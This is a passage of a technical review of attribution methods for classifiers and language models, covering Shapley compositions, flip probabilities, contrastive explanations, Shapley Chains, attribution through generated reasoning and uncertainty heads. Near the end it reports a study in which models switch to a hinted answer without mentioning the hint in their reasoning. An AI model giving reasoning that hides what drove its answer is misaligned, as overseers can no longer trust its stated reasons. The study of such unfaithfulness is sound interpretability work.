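The first coordinate compares class 1 with class 2, and the second compares those two classes combined with class 3. Two numbers are enough because two of the probabilities determine the third. The constants in front ensure that distances between distributions don't depend on the order of the classes. The uniform distribution becomes (0, 0), and the prediction in the example with features A and B becomes (0.707, 0.408).

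The Shapley composition then takes three steps to compute. First, for every set S of known features, the method averages the coordinates of the model's predictions given those features and subtracts their overall average. Second, it applies the Shapley formula to each coordinate. Third, it converts each feature's vector back into a distribution.

The baseline differs slightly from the usual one because the method averages logarithms of ratios. If a model with two classes gives the first class a probability of 0.9 for one person and 0.5 for another, the ordinary average is 0.7. The corresponding odds are 9 and 1, and averaging their logarithms and converting back gives odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75.

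In the example, A has the vector (0, 0) and a uniform composition, so it contributes nothing. B has the composition (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), so it multiplies the ratio of the first class's probability to that of each other class by 2.7. These numbers match the prediction only because the baseline was uniform and A had no effect. In general, a composition describes a change in the class probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

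For a softmax classifier, Shapley compositions can be computed from logit attributions. The log-ratios are weighted sums of logits, and the Shapley value preserves weighted sums. A feature's composition is therefore the softmax of its row in the table of logit attributions, provided that both calculations treat unknown features in the same way. Softmax turns feature A's row, (2, 2, 2), into the uniform distribution and feature B's row, (1, 0, 0), into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). The full table thus contains all the information in the Shapley compositions. The arbitrary part of the logits is a problem only if someone reads one column by itself.

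Noé and colleagues proved that the Shapley composition is the only attribution that satisfies Shapley's four axioms in this geometry. One of these axioms, efficiency, means here that adding all the compositions to the baseline distribution, in the sense defined above, gives the prediction.

This is consistent with the theorem of Biccari and colleagues, which rules out any transfer of credit between outputs. Noé and colleagues apply the axioms to u₁ and u₂ instead of the probabilities, so the attributions for u₁ are its ordinary Shapley values and do not depend on u₂. The classes affect each other only when one converts the vectors back into distributions. The method does not satisfy efficiency on the original scale, since its scores no longer add up to the change in each probability.

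Noé and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Iris dataset, in which a model has to identify three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. For one flower of the species *versicolor*, they measure each feature's overall contribution by the length of its vector:

| Feature | Length of its vector |
|---|---|
| Petal width | 1.27 |
| Petal length | 1.02 |
| Sepal width | 0.36 |
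| Sepal length | 0.28 |

The direction of the vector shows which classes a feature favours. The vectors for petal width and petal length point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Petal length hardly moves the prediction along the direction for the species *virginica* (0.01), so it mainly favours *versicolor* over *setosa*.

The 0.01 does not imply that petal length has little influence on the probability of *virginica*, although Noé and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the first of three equal logits and subtracts 1 from the second. It doesn't move the prediction along the direction of the third class, yet it lowers that class's probability from 0.333 to 0.245, because the first class's probability rises by more than the second's falls.

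With more classes, one can choose coordinates that compare groups of classes. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plot one coordinate that compares 0 with 6 and another that compares 1 with 7 and 8. Ten classes require nine coordinates, so a single plot can show only part of the explanation. Noé and colleagues also draw each composition as a bar chart with one bar per class.

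The length of the vector can mislead when some classes are very unlikely. A feature that lowers a third class from one in a million to one in a billion has a vector of length 5.6. A feature that moves the two main classes from 50:50 to 90:10 has a vector of length 1.6, although it matters far more for the prediction. The logarithm is also undefined if a model gives a class a probability of exactly 0, as some decision trees do. Noé and colleagues offer their small experiments as illustrations and do not test whether the compositions help people understand a model.

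### The probability that a feature flips the class

*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the probabilities but treats the prediction as a random draw. Its method gives the probability that revealing a feature changes the drawn class from, say, cat to dog.

One method draws a class by adding random noise to each logit and taking the class with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this selects each class with exactly its softmax probability. The method then reveals the feature being explained, keeps the same noise and checks whether the selected class has changed. Averaging over all sets of known features with the Shapley weights gives the probability of each possible change from one class to another.

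The draws must use the same noise. If each had its own and two classes were equally likely, the class would change half the time even for a feature that has no effect.

In the example, A never flips the class because it raises all three totals equally. B flips it from class 2 to class 1 with a probability of 0.121 and from class 3 to class 1 with the same probability. B can't cause any other flip, since it raises only the first total. If qᵢ(s→r) is the probability that feature i flips the class from s to r, then

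φᵢ(pᵣ) = Σₛ [qᵢ(s→r) − qᵢ(r→s)]

The flips into a class minus the flips out of it equal the feature's ordinary Shapley value for that class's probability. For B and class 1 this is 0.121 + 0.121 = 0.243, apart from rounding.

The flips also include effects that cancel in the Shapley value. Suppose an output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Each feature raises the output to 1 if it comes first and lowers it to 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Franceschi and colleagues report that each feature flips the output with probability 1.

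They also ranked the features of a classifier for the Iris dataset, once by the probability of any flip and once by the sum of the absolute Shapley values for the three classes. The rankings differed for about 80 percent of the training flowers, and around a third of these differences involved the top feature. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but this comparison doesn't show which ranking is better.

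In the example, the results depend on how one generates the random draws, although Franceschi and colleagues write that they do not. Suppose one instead draws a single number between 0 and 1 and gives each class an interval as long as its probability, in the order 1, 2, 3. Revealing B lengthens the first interval and shifts the others. The class now flips from 2 to 1 with a probability of 0.243 and from 3 to 2 with a probability of 0.121. The net change for each class is the same as before, but the individual flips differ, and the total probability of a flip rises from 0.243 to 0.364. The Gumbel version seems more sensible, because a feature that favours only class 1 should not flip anything to class 2, but it is still a convention rather than a fact about the model.

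Shapley compositions and flip probabilities can rank features very differently. Three cases with two classes show this:

| Effect of the feature on the first class | Change in log-odds | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 0.5 to 0.91 | 2.3 | 0.41 |
| Raises it from 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.3 | 0.009 |
| Raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in one order, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 in the other | 0 | 0.8 |

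The change in log-odds, which determines the Shapley composition, measures the strength of the evidence, so it is the same in the first two cases. The flip probability measures how often the feature would change a randomly drawn answer. But many classifiers always return the most likely class, and in the second case such a classifier would give the same answer with or without the feature.

Franceschi and colleagues used flips to compare specific classes in images. In a photo that a network classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail produced flips from "fox squirrel", while parts of the face produced flips from a breed of terrier. They kept the 25 most probable classes and merged the rest, because the number of possible flips grows with the square of the number of classes.

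They did the same with language models, using around 100 possible words. In sentences such as "He works as a …", changing the subject to "she" flipped the next word with a probability of 0.80 in GPT-2. The most common flip was from "pilot" to "nurse", with a probability of 0.29. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the probability of any flip was 0.46, and the most common was from "lawyer" to "nurse", at 0.07.

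### Contrasts in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and much of what makes one token likely also makes many others likely. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The word "dog" stands out when the attribution explains why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" stands out when the alternative is "walking".

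Yin and Neubig tested such contrasts on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrasts generally ranked these deciding words higher than ordinary attributions did, especially when they were far from the predicted word.

They also asked ten graduate students which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and collected 4,000 answers. Without an explanation, 61.4 percent of the answers were correct. Contrasts raised accuracy from 64.0 to 65.6 percent for gradient times input and from 63.1 to 64.6 percent for a method that erases one word at a time. Both gains are statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, the students were right about half the time, no better than guessing, whichever explanation they saw.

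The predicted token can be contrasted with every other token, but many of these contrasts are alike. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 alternatives by their attributions and found that they formed meaningful clusters. When the predicted word was "he", for example, the female pronouns fell in the same cluster. A few contrasts may therefore represent the rest.

Stronger evidence for contrasts comes from an experiment on translation models. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that help a model use context to choose the right word, such as the correct pronoun. They forced one head at a time to attend to a relevant word and measured whether the model then chose correctly more often. They also checked whether gradients could identify the helpful heads without this slow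 procedure.

The result depended heavily on the target. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful cases come first in the ranking. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the log-probability of the correct word scored 0.005, while six contrasts between correct and incorrect words scored 0.39 to 0.54. The gap was much smaller in one test with another model, Qwen 2.5, where the log-probability scored 0.36 and the contrasts scored 0.45 to 0.52.

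The log-probability probably did poorly because it compares the correct word with the whole vocabulary, most of which is irrelevant to the choice between two pronouns. Anything that raises all logits equally cannot explain the result, because the log-probability already ignores it. The test also favors contrasts, because it measures how often the model ranks the correct version above the incorrect ones.

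*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why language models fail on common benchmarks. The team found the first wrong token in an answer and explained the difference between its logit and that of a token that would have made the answer correct. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B included a comma. The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma in this model, but clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

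For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring words until the model no longer gave the wrong token a higher probability than the correct one. They had to hide 1.7 tokens on average with their attribution method, a modified form of gradient times input, and 3.7 with plain gradients. The scores therefore identify words that drive the errors.

The main difficulty was finding a suitable alternative, meaning a single token that would lead the model back to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues found one for only 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The exact choice may matter less than this suggests, because when they tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. But even with a good alternative, many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. All the models had 8 billion parameters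 or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

Some methods explain a single token without comparing it with another. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the token's logit, which removes anything that all logits share. In the example with three classes, A would score 2 − 2 = 0 and B would score 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The method skips this step when it compares two tokens, because the average cancels in the difference.

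*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains the probability itself, to detect answers that contradict the documents a model has retrieved. It reads out the probability of the next token after each step of the network and credits each step with the change. These changes add up exactly to the final probability. But attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, and because of the softmax, their separate effects on the probability don't add up to the layer's total. *TPA* therefore divides that total according to the exponential of each head's contribution to the token's logit. Exponentials are always positive, so a head that makes the token less likely still gets some credit when the layer as a whole makes it more likely.

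Other methods explain a whole answer at once. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens as the target. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a chosen part of a stored answer by the probabilities of its tokens. It then hides words in the prompt and divides the change in score among them. It keeps the answer fixed, although the model might have written something else without those words.

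## Outputs that are fed into later outputs

A classifier chain predicts several labels one after another. The first classifier sees only the features, the second sees the features and the first prediction, and each later classifier also sees all the earlier predictions:

f₁(x) = g₁(x)

f₂(x) = g₂(x, f₁(x))

f₃(x) = g₃(x, f₁(x), f₂(x))

A classifier chain feeds each label into the classifiers for later labels, which lets the model use links between them. It follows the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a set of labels is the product of each label's probability given the features and the labels before it. The order of the labels makes no difference in theory, but *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) points out that it affects performance in practice. Early mistakes can also spread. According to *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019),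 the classifiers learn from the true earlier labels but have to rely on predicted ones when they are used on new data.

*Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain that predicts obesity and then psoriasis, a skin disease, from genetics, environment, physical activity and eating habits. Predicted obesity is a strong input to the psoriasis classifier, and physical activity and eating habits affect the psoriasis prediction only through it. The classifier's Shapley values therefore give credit to predicted obesity and none to physical activity or eating habits. A doctor who looked only at the Shapley values of the four features might conclude that the prediction depends on nothing the patient can change.

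### How Shapley Chains divides the credit

Shapley Chains passes the credit of each earlier prediction back to the features. A made-up chain shows the steps. Let G stand for genetic risk, V for environment, D for poor diet and E for exercise. Each is 1 for the patient and 0 at the baseline. The scores for obesity and psoriasis are

f₁ = 2G + 4D − 2E = 4

f₂ = G + 2V + 0.5f₁ = 5

The method has four steps:

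1. Compute the direct contributions, which are the Shapley values of each classifier with earlier predictions treated as ordinary inputs. For obesity they are 2 for genetics, 4 for diet and −2 for exercise. For psoriasis they are 1 for genetics, 2 for environment and 2 for predicted obesity.
2. Turn the direct contributions into weights. If Φₖ(u) is the direct contribution of input u to output k, its weight Wₖ(u) is |Φₖ(u)| divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of all inputs to output k. For obesity, the weights are 0.25 for genetics, 0.5 for diet and 0.25 for exercise.
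3. Find each feature's share of each output over all routes through the chain. For the first output, the share Z₁(xᵢ) is the weight W₁(xᵢ). For later outputs it is Zₖ(xᵢ) = Wₖ(xᵢ) + Σ Wₖ(yₗ) · Zₗ(xᵢ), where the sum runs over all earlier outputs yₗ.
4. Multiply the direct contribution of each earlier output by the feature's share of that output, and add up the results. This gives the feature's indirect contribution.

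Predicted obesity contributes 2 to the psoriasis score, so the indirect contributions are 0.5 for genetics, 1 for diet and 0.5 for exercise.

The recursion in step 3 matters only from the third output on. Suppose a third classifier predicts arthritis, and predicted psoriasis contributes 10 points to its score. The weights for psoriasis are 0.2 for genetics, 0.4 for environment and 0.4 for predicted obesity. Genetics therefore has a share of 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.3 and receives 3 of the 10 points. Environment receives 4, diet 2 and exercise 1. The number of indirect routes grows quickly, to 7 per feature for the fourth output and 511 for the tenth, but the recursion avoids listing them.

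The features' shares of every output add up to 1. This is true of the first output because the weights for each output add up to 1. For a later output, the recursion replaces each earlier output's weight with feature shares that add up to that weight, so the total is still 1. In the example, the indirect contributions add up to the 2 points of predicted obesity, and the direct and indirect contributions together add up to the full score of 5.

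Using absolute values loses the signs. Exercise lowers the obesity score by 2 and therefore the psoriasis score by 1, but the method gives it +0.5. Ayad and colleagues say they use absolute values for simplicity and that raw Shapley values can replace them. The raw values have to be used in both the numerator and the denominator. The signed weights are then 2/4, 4/4 and −2/4, and the indirect contributions are 1, 2 and −1, which still add up to 2. If only the numerator keeps its sign, the contributions add up to 1.

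Signed weights can't be computed when the obesity score is 0, because they require dividing by that score. This would happen if exercise contributed −6. Absolute weights avoid the division by zero, but predicted obesity would then have no credit to pass back. Diet and exercise would both score 0 for psoriasis, although diet raises the psoriasis score by 2 and exercise lowers it by 3.

### Whether ordinary Shapley values miss the indirect route

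Ayad and colleagues argue that SHAP misses indirect contributions. This depends on which function it explains. Inserting the obesity formula into the psoriasis formula gives a function of the original features alone:

f₂ = G + 2V + 0.5(2G + 4D − 2E) = 2G + 2V + 2D − E

Its Shapley values can be read off the formula, and they include the route through obesity:

| Explanation of the psoriasis score | Genetics | Environment | Diet | Exercise | Predicted obesity |
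|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last classifier alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley Chains, absolute weights | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Shapley Chains, signed weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | – |
| Whole chain as one function | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | – |

Standard software can produce the last row if it is applied to a function that takes only the features and runs all the classifiers in the chain. Hiding the patient's diet then changes the obesity prediction that the psoriasis classifier receives. Shapley Chains also separates the direct and indirect parts. Of the 2 points for genetics, 1 is direct and 1 comes through predicted obesity. This split is useful, for example, to a clinic that wants to know which scores would change if it replaced the obesity classifier with a measurement.

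SHAP also shows no indirect route when it explains a separate psoriasis classifier trained on the features alone, because that model has no such route. It may still give diet and exercise nonzero scores, since a classifier that does not take obesity as an input may learn to use them directly.

The last two rows of the table agree because both formulas are linear. They can differ if the chain passes on a yes-or-no label. Suppose the obesity score is 3D + G, the label is 1 if the score is at least 3, and the psoriasis score equals the label. Diet alone determines the label, so the Shapley values for the whole chain are 1 for diet and 0 for genetics. If the direct contributions for obesity come from its score, Shapley Chains gives genetics 0.25, its share of that score, which violates the null player axiom.

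### Experiments with classifier chains

Ayad and colleagues first tested the method on data with two binary features and three labels. The label *and* is 1 if both features are 1, *or* is 1 if at least one is, and *xor* is 1 if exactly one is. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, which separate classes with a straight line. *Classifier Chains* (2019) illustrates that no straight line in the plane of the two features separates the points where *xor* is 1 from those where it is 0. The task becomes easy with the other two labels as inputs, because *xor* equals *or* minus *and*.

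There are six possible orders, and the contributions of the two features to *xor* depend on its position:

| Position of *xor* in the chain | Contributions of the two features |
|---|---|
| Last | Indirect only |
| Second | Direct and indirect |
| First | None |

With separate classifiers, SHAP gave both features a score of zero for *xor*. That score is right for the model, because a logistic regression given only the two features cannot learn *xor*. Ayad and colleagues take the zeros as evidence that SHAP misses the features' contributions, but their experiment compares a model that cannot learn *xor* with one that can.

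Explaining the whole chain with ordinary Shapley values would have been a better comparison. Suppose the four possible inputs are equally common, the first two classifiers are always correct, and the last one computes *or* minus *and*. The average prediction for *xor* is 0.5. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 when *xor* is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, so the features get credit without a special method for chains.

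The second experiment used the Adult Income dataset, which describes more than 32,500 people. Ayad and colleagues removed race, education and native country, and again used logistic regressions to predict sex, occupation and income. Weekly working hours contributed more to the occupation prediction indirectly than directly. They explain this by the link between sex and occupation. Employer type ranked above capital gains with Shapley Chains but below them with separate classifiers.

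The feature scores were also larger in Shapley Chains. Ayad and colleagues say this confirms that SHAP misses some contributions, but the scores could also be larger because the chain is a different model from the separate classifiers, and its later classifiers have more inputs. Making all contributions positive can also enlarge a feature's total, because opposing direct and indirect effects no longer cancel.

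Changing the order of the three outputs mostly changed the size of the features' scores and had little effect on their ranking. Ayad and colleagues also give a formula that averages a feature's scores over all orders. But each order is a separately trained model, so the average may not describe any of them. On the *xor* data, it would include the two chains that cannot predict *xor*.

They validate the results by human judgement. For instance, they prefer the higher rank for type of employer because it makes more sense to them. They did not run a deletion test, which could have checked whether hiding working hours changes the occupation prediction mainly by changing the predicted sex.

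### Generated text as a long chain

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that when a model generates text, a word in the prompt can affect the final prediction directly or through the tokens generated in between. Explaining one step given the text so far is therefore different from explaining the whole generation in terms of the prompt.

Suppose a prompt states a price, and a model writes one line of calculation before its answer. It writes the correct line with a probability of 0.8, or 0.2 if the price is hidden. After the correct line, it gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.9, and after any other line with a probability of 0.1, whatever the prompt contains. The effect of the price depends on the target:

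| Target | Price shown | Price hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, with the correct line held fixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct line and correct answer together | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Correct answer after whatever line the model writes | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The zero in the first row is the same zero that diet and exercise received from the psoriasis classifier.

Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution goes to text the model has already generated. On 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens, the tokens already generated received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy".

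Nguyen then held the generated text fixed and attributed each token to the prompt alone. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the previous one, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. This method measures how much each prompt token matters given the text so far, but leaves out its influence on that text.

The problem grows when models reason at length before answering. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. The reasoning received about 80 percent of the attribution when it was short and more than 90 percent when it was long. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution fell from 26 percent when the model answered directly to below 10 percent when it reasoned first, although its answers were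 correct both times.

Their method, FlashTrace, passes the credit back much as Shapley Chains does. It first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning, then attributes the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they received, to the text before them. If the first pass gave the prompt 10 percent of the credit and the second gave it 40 percent of the reasoning's credit, the prompt would end up with 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 46 percent. The other 54 percent would stay with the reasoning, because Pan and colleagues use only one extra pass.

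On tasks in which the model had to follow a series of variable assignments, FlashTrace placed 51 to 76 percent of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking. No other method tested exceeded 26 percent. A version that traces every reasoning token separately did somewhat better in a deletion test on multi-step questions (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better), but it took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7.

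Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow every route back to the prompt. They compute how much each piece of generated text depends on everything before it, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then use the same recursion as Shapley Chains, so the prompt receives all the credit.

They compared this with adding up only the direct influence of the prompt, using five attribution methods, four models and three datasets. Their version did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, though sometimes by as little as 0.001. In another test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. The figure rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B when the scores came from hiding one sentence at a time.

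Setting negative scores to zero removes from the attribution any words that count against the output. Walker and Ewetz report that negative scores make the recursion unstable: signs flip and values grow uncontrollably. But in their test, the version with negative scores also lacked the rescaling, which by itself prevents such growth when all scores are positive. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from the negative scores.

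*DeltaTrace* keeps the signs and can explain a stored response as a whole. Its target corresponds to the second row of the table, and its baseline replaces the prompt tokens with end-of-text markers. On six retrieval tasks, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace. It also did better in deletion tests on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. These tests measure the probability of the whole response, which is what DeltaTrace explains, while FlashTrace starts from the final answer.

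*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target without a fixed baseline. For each prompt token, the method averages the probability of the response over every token that could replace it, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability in that context. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability to this average. Because the method changes one token at a time, a price that appears twice in the prompt could score close to zero in both places.

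All these methods keep the generated text fixed. Letting the text change, as in the last row of the table, requires generating new text for each altered prompt. Nguyen treats this as a separate question.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did generate new reasoning for altered prompts. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They then studied cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. If p(prompt, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

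direct = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Unlike the two parts in Shapley Chains, these effects don't have to add up to the total change, because the hint and the new reasoning can reinforce each other.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata contained the answer, but the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested answer and the correct answers to the example questions. An attribution that holds the reasoning fixed would therefore miss more of the influence of the black squares than of the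 metadata.

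## Predicted values, predicted uncertainty and dependence between outputs

Some networks predict how uncertain they are as well as what they expect. They have one head for the mean μ(x), which is the predicted value, and another for the variance σ²(x), which is the expected squared distance between the predicted and the true value. Training usually assumes that true values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the mean. For an example with true value y, it minimises

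log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

The second term raises the loss sharply when the variance is small and the error is large, while the first term increases with the variance whatever the error. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when the variance equals their average squared error.

A feature can affect the variance without affecting the mean. If someone bets on a fair coin, for example, the average winnings are 0 whatever the stake, but a higher stake increases their variance. An attribution for the mean gives the stake a score of 0, even though the stake alone determines the variance.

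Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this with 500 data points from the function

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| ε

where ε is random noise. Feature x₁ sets the mean and x₂ sets only the amount of noise. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which treats its own weights as uncertain, and measured the slopes of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the weights. As expected, x₂ drove the aleatoric uncertainty. Feature x₁ drove the epistemic uncertainty, probably because few of the training points had high values of x₁.

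One of the real datasets describes a ship's gas turbine. Two of its features, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, had the same value in every example. The network therefore learned almost no effect of these features on its prediction, but its epistemic uncertainty rose steeply when they changed. Someone who looked only at the attributions for the predicted value might drop both features and lose a useful warning.

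### Attributing the variance head

Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, apply ordinary attribution methods to the variance head. To predict variance, an existing network needs only one more output and some further training. They first train on the squared error alone and then switch to the loss above, because training on that loss from the start can be unstable.

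The main test used artificial data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the mean and the other five determined only the noise. Attributions for the mean did not identify the noise features. The methods tried on the variance head were Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution.

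They compared these with two methods designed for uncertainty. CLUE searches for a similar input with less uncertainty and scores each feature by how much it had to change. InfoSHAP trains a second model to predict the size of the errors and calculates Shapley values for that model. For 200 test examples of each kind, the table shows how many of the five noise features ranked in the top five, averaged over repeated runs. The last column gives the noise features' share of all attribution.

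| Method | Found, most uncertain examples | Found, random examples | Found, least uncertain examples | Share of attribution, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head, Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Variance head, integrated gradients | 100% | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| Variance head, LRP | 100% | 97% | 100% | 47% |
| InfoSHAP | 60% | 55% | 58% | 10% |
| CLUE | 85% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

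An even split over 75 features would give the five noise features 6.7 percent of the attribution, so CLUE hardly distinguished them from the rest. The comparison with InfoSHAP is less clear because InfoSHAP explained a different type of model, one built from decision trees.

Noise features are harder to find for a single example than on average over 200. For individual examples, Shapley values for the variance head placed 70 percent of the noise features in the top five, compared with 49 percent for InfoSHAP. The artificial data also used separate features for the mean and the noise, whereas many features in real data probably affect both.

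For real data, Iversen and colleagues added random noise to the three features that ranked highest for the variance, then measured the change in rank correlation between the predicted variance and the actual errors. On an aircraft-control dataset, the correlation fell by 0.17 with Shapley values and by 0.03 with CLUE. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, it hardly changed with any method, which they attribute to the small amount of data.

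The best attribution method depends on the data. In an image test, each picture contained a white digit that gave the mean and a grey digit that gave the standard deviation. LRP placed 94 percent of the variance attribution on the grey digit, while integrated gradients placed 38 percent there and 62 percent on the white digit. If the baseline was a black image, this may partly be because white pixels are further from black than grey ones, which increases their scores. The network had separate layers for the mean and the variance, so this test does not show how well the methods separate two heads on a shared trunk.

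Variance heads can be wrong. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) lists overfitting of the variance, difficult optimisation and collapse of the hidden features among the common problems. A network that has nearly memorised its training data makes small errors there and may learn a variance that is too small for new data. An attribution would then correctly explain the model's output, but that output would be the wrong variance. Jordahn and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training the mean first, then fitting the variance on separate data using features from several layers of the trained network.

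### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. If M networks predict y₁, …, y_M with average ȳ, the variance of the ensemble is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attribute this variance by first explaining each network separately. If a network's attributions add up to its prediction, the variance of the predictions is the variance of a sum:

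s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, which varies between networks, and the covariance measures whether two features' scores rise and fall together across the networks. The result is a table with an entry for every pair of features, whose diagonal entries (i = j) measure how much a single feature's score varies across the networks.

Suppose two networks give three features the scores in the first two rows below:

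| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Variance of the scores (diagonal) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Variance plus covariances with other features | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Feature 3 contributes most to both predictions but nothing to the uncertainty, because its contribution is the same in each network. The contributions of features 1 and 2 differ between networks in opposite directions, so the differences partly cancel. The ensemble variance is therefore 1, although the variances on the diagonal add up to 5. Including the covariances gives the correct total and a negative score for feature 2.

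The covariances add up to the variance of the prediction only if the attributions add up to the prediction itself. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so the covariances add up to the variance of that difference, and the baseline prediction may also vary between networks.

Bley and colleagues compared the options in deletion tests on seven datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and the 100 most uncertain test examples in each dataset. The score is the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty, so lower is better. The diagonal version with LRP averaged 0.269, and the version with covariances averaged 0.284. Applying LRP directly to the ensemble variance gave 0.288, sampled Shapley values gave 0.303 and integrated gradients gave 0.333. The diagonal version may do better because covariances describe the original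 input and become unreliable as the test removes more features.

They also trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female without showing it anyone wearing glasses. On test images with glasses, the attributions for the uncertainty highlighted the glasses, and this effect shrank after further training on faces with glasses. The result is plausible, but they selected the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most, which makes the change look larger than it would on typical images.

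For models with several outputs, Bley and colleagues add up the variances of the outputs, as they do for an ensemble that predicts 24 hourly electricity prices. Attributing this sum to the input features shows which ones make the networks disagree about the day as a whole, but the sum ignores whether the prices for different hours are likely to be wrong together.

### How reliable are attributions of ensemble variance?

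An evaluation by Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, casts doubt on using deletion tests alone. They applied the diagonal method to a dataset of wines with 11 features and to images of handwritten digits. They ran one network repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its neurons each time (Monte Carlo dropout), instead of training many networks. The table shows some of the results for wine.

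| Attribution method | Rank correlation between repeats | Cosine similarity between repeats | Deletion test (lower is better) | Response to an extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.22 | −0.50 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.21 | −2.01 |

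LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions for randomly altered copies of the input, so its attributions contain random errors, as do sampled Shapley values. The covariance method can't separate these errors from real disagreement between the networks, so the resulting ranking of features is almost random.

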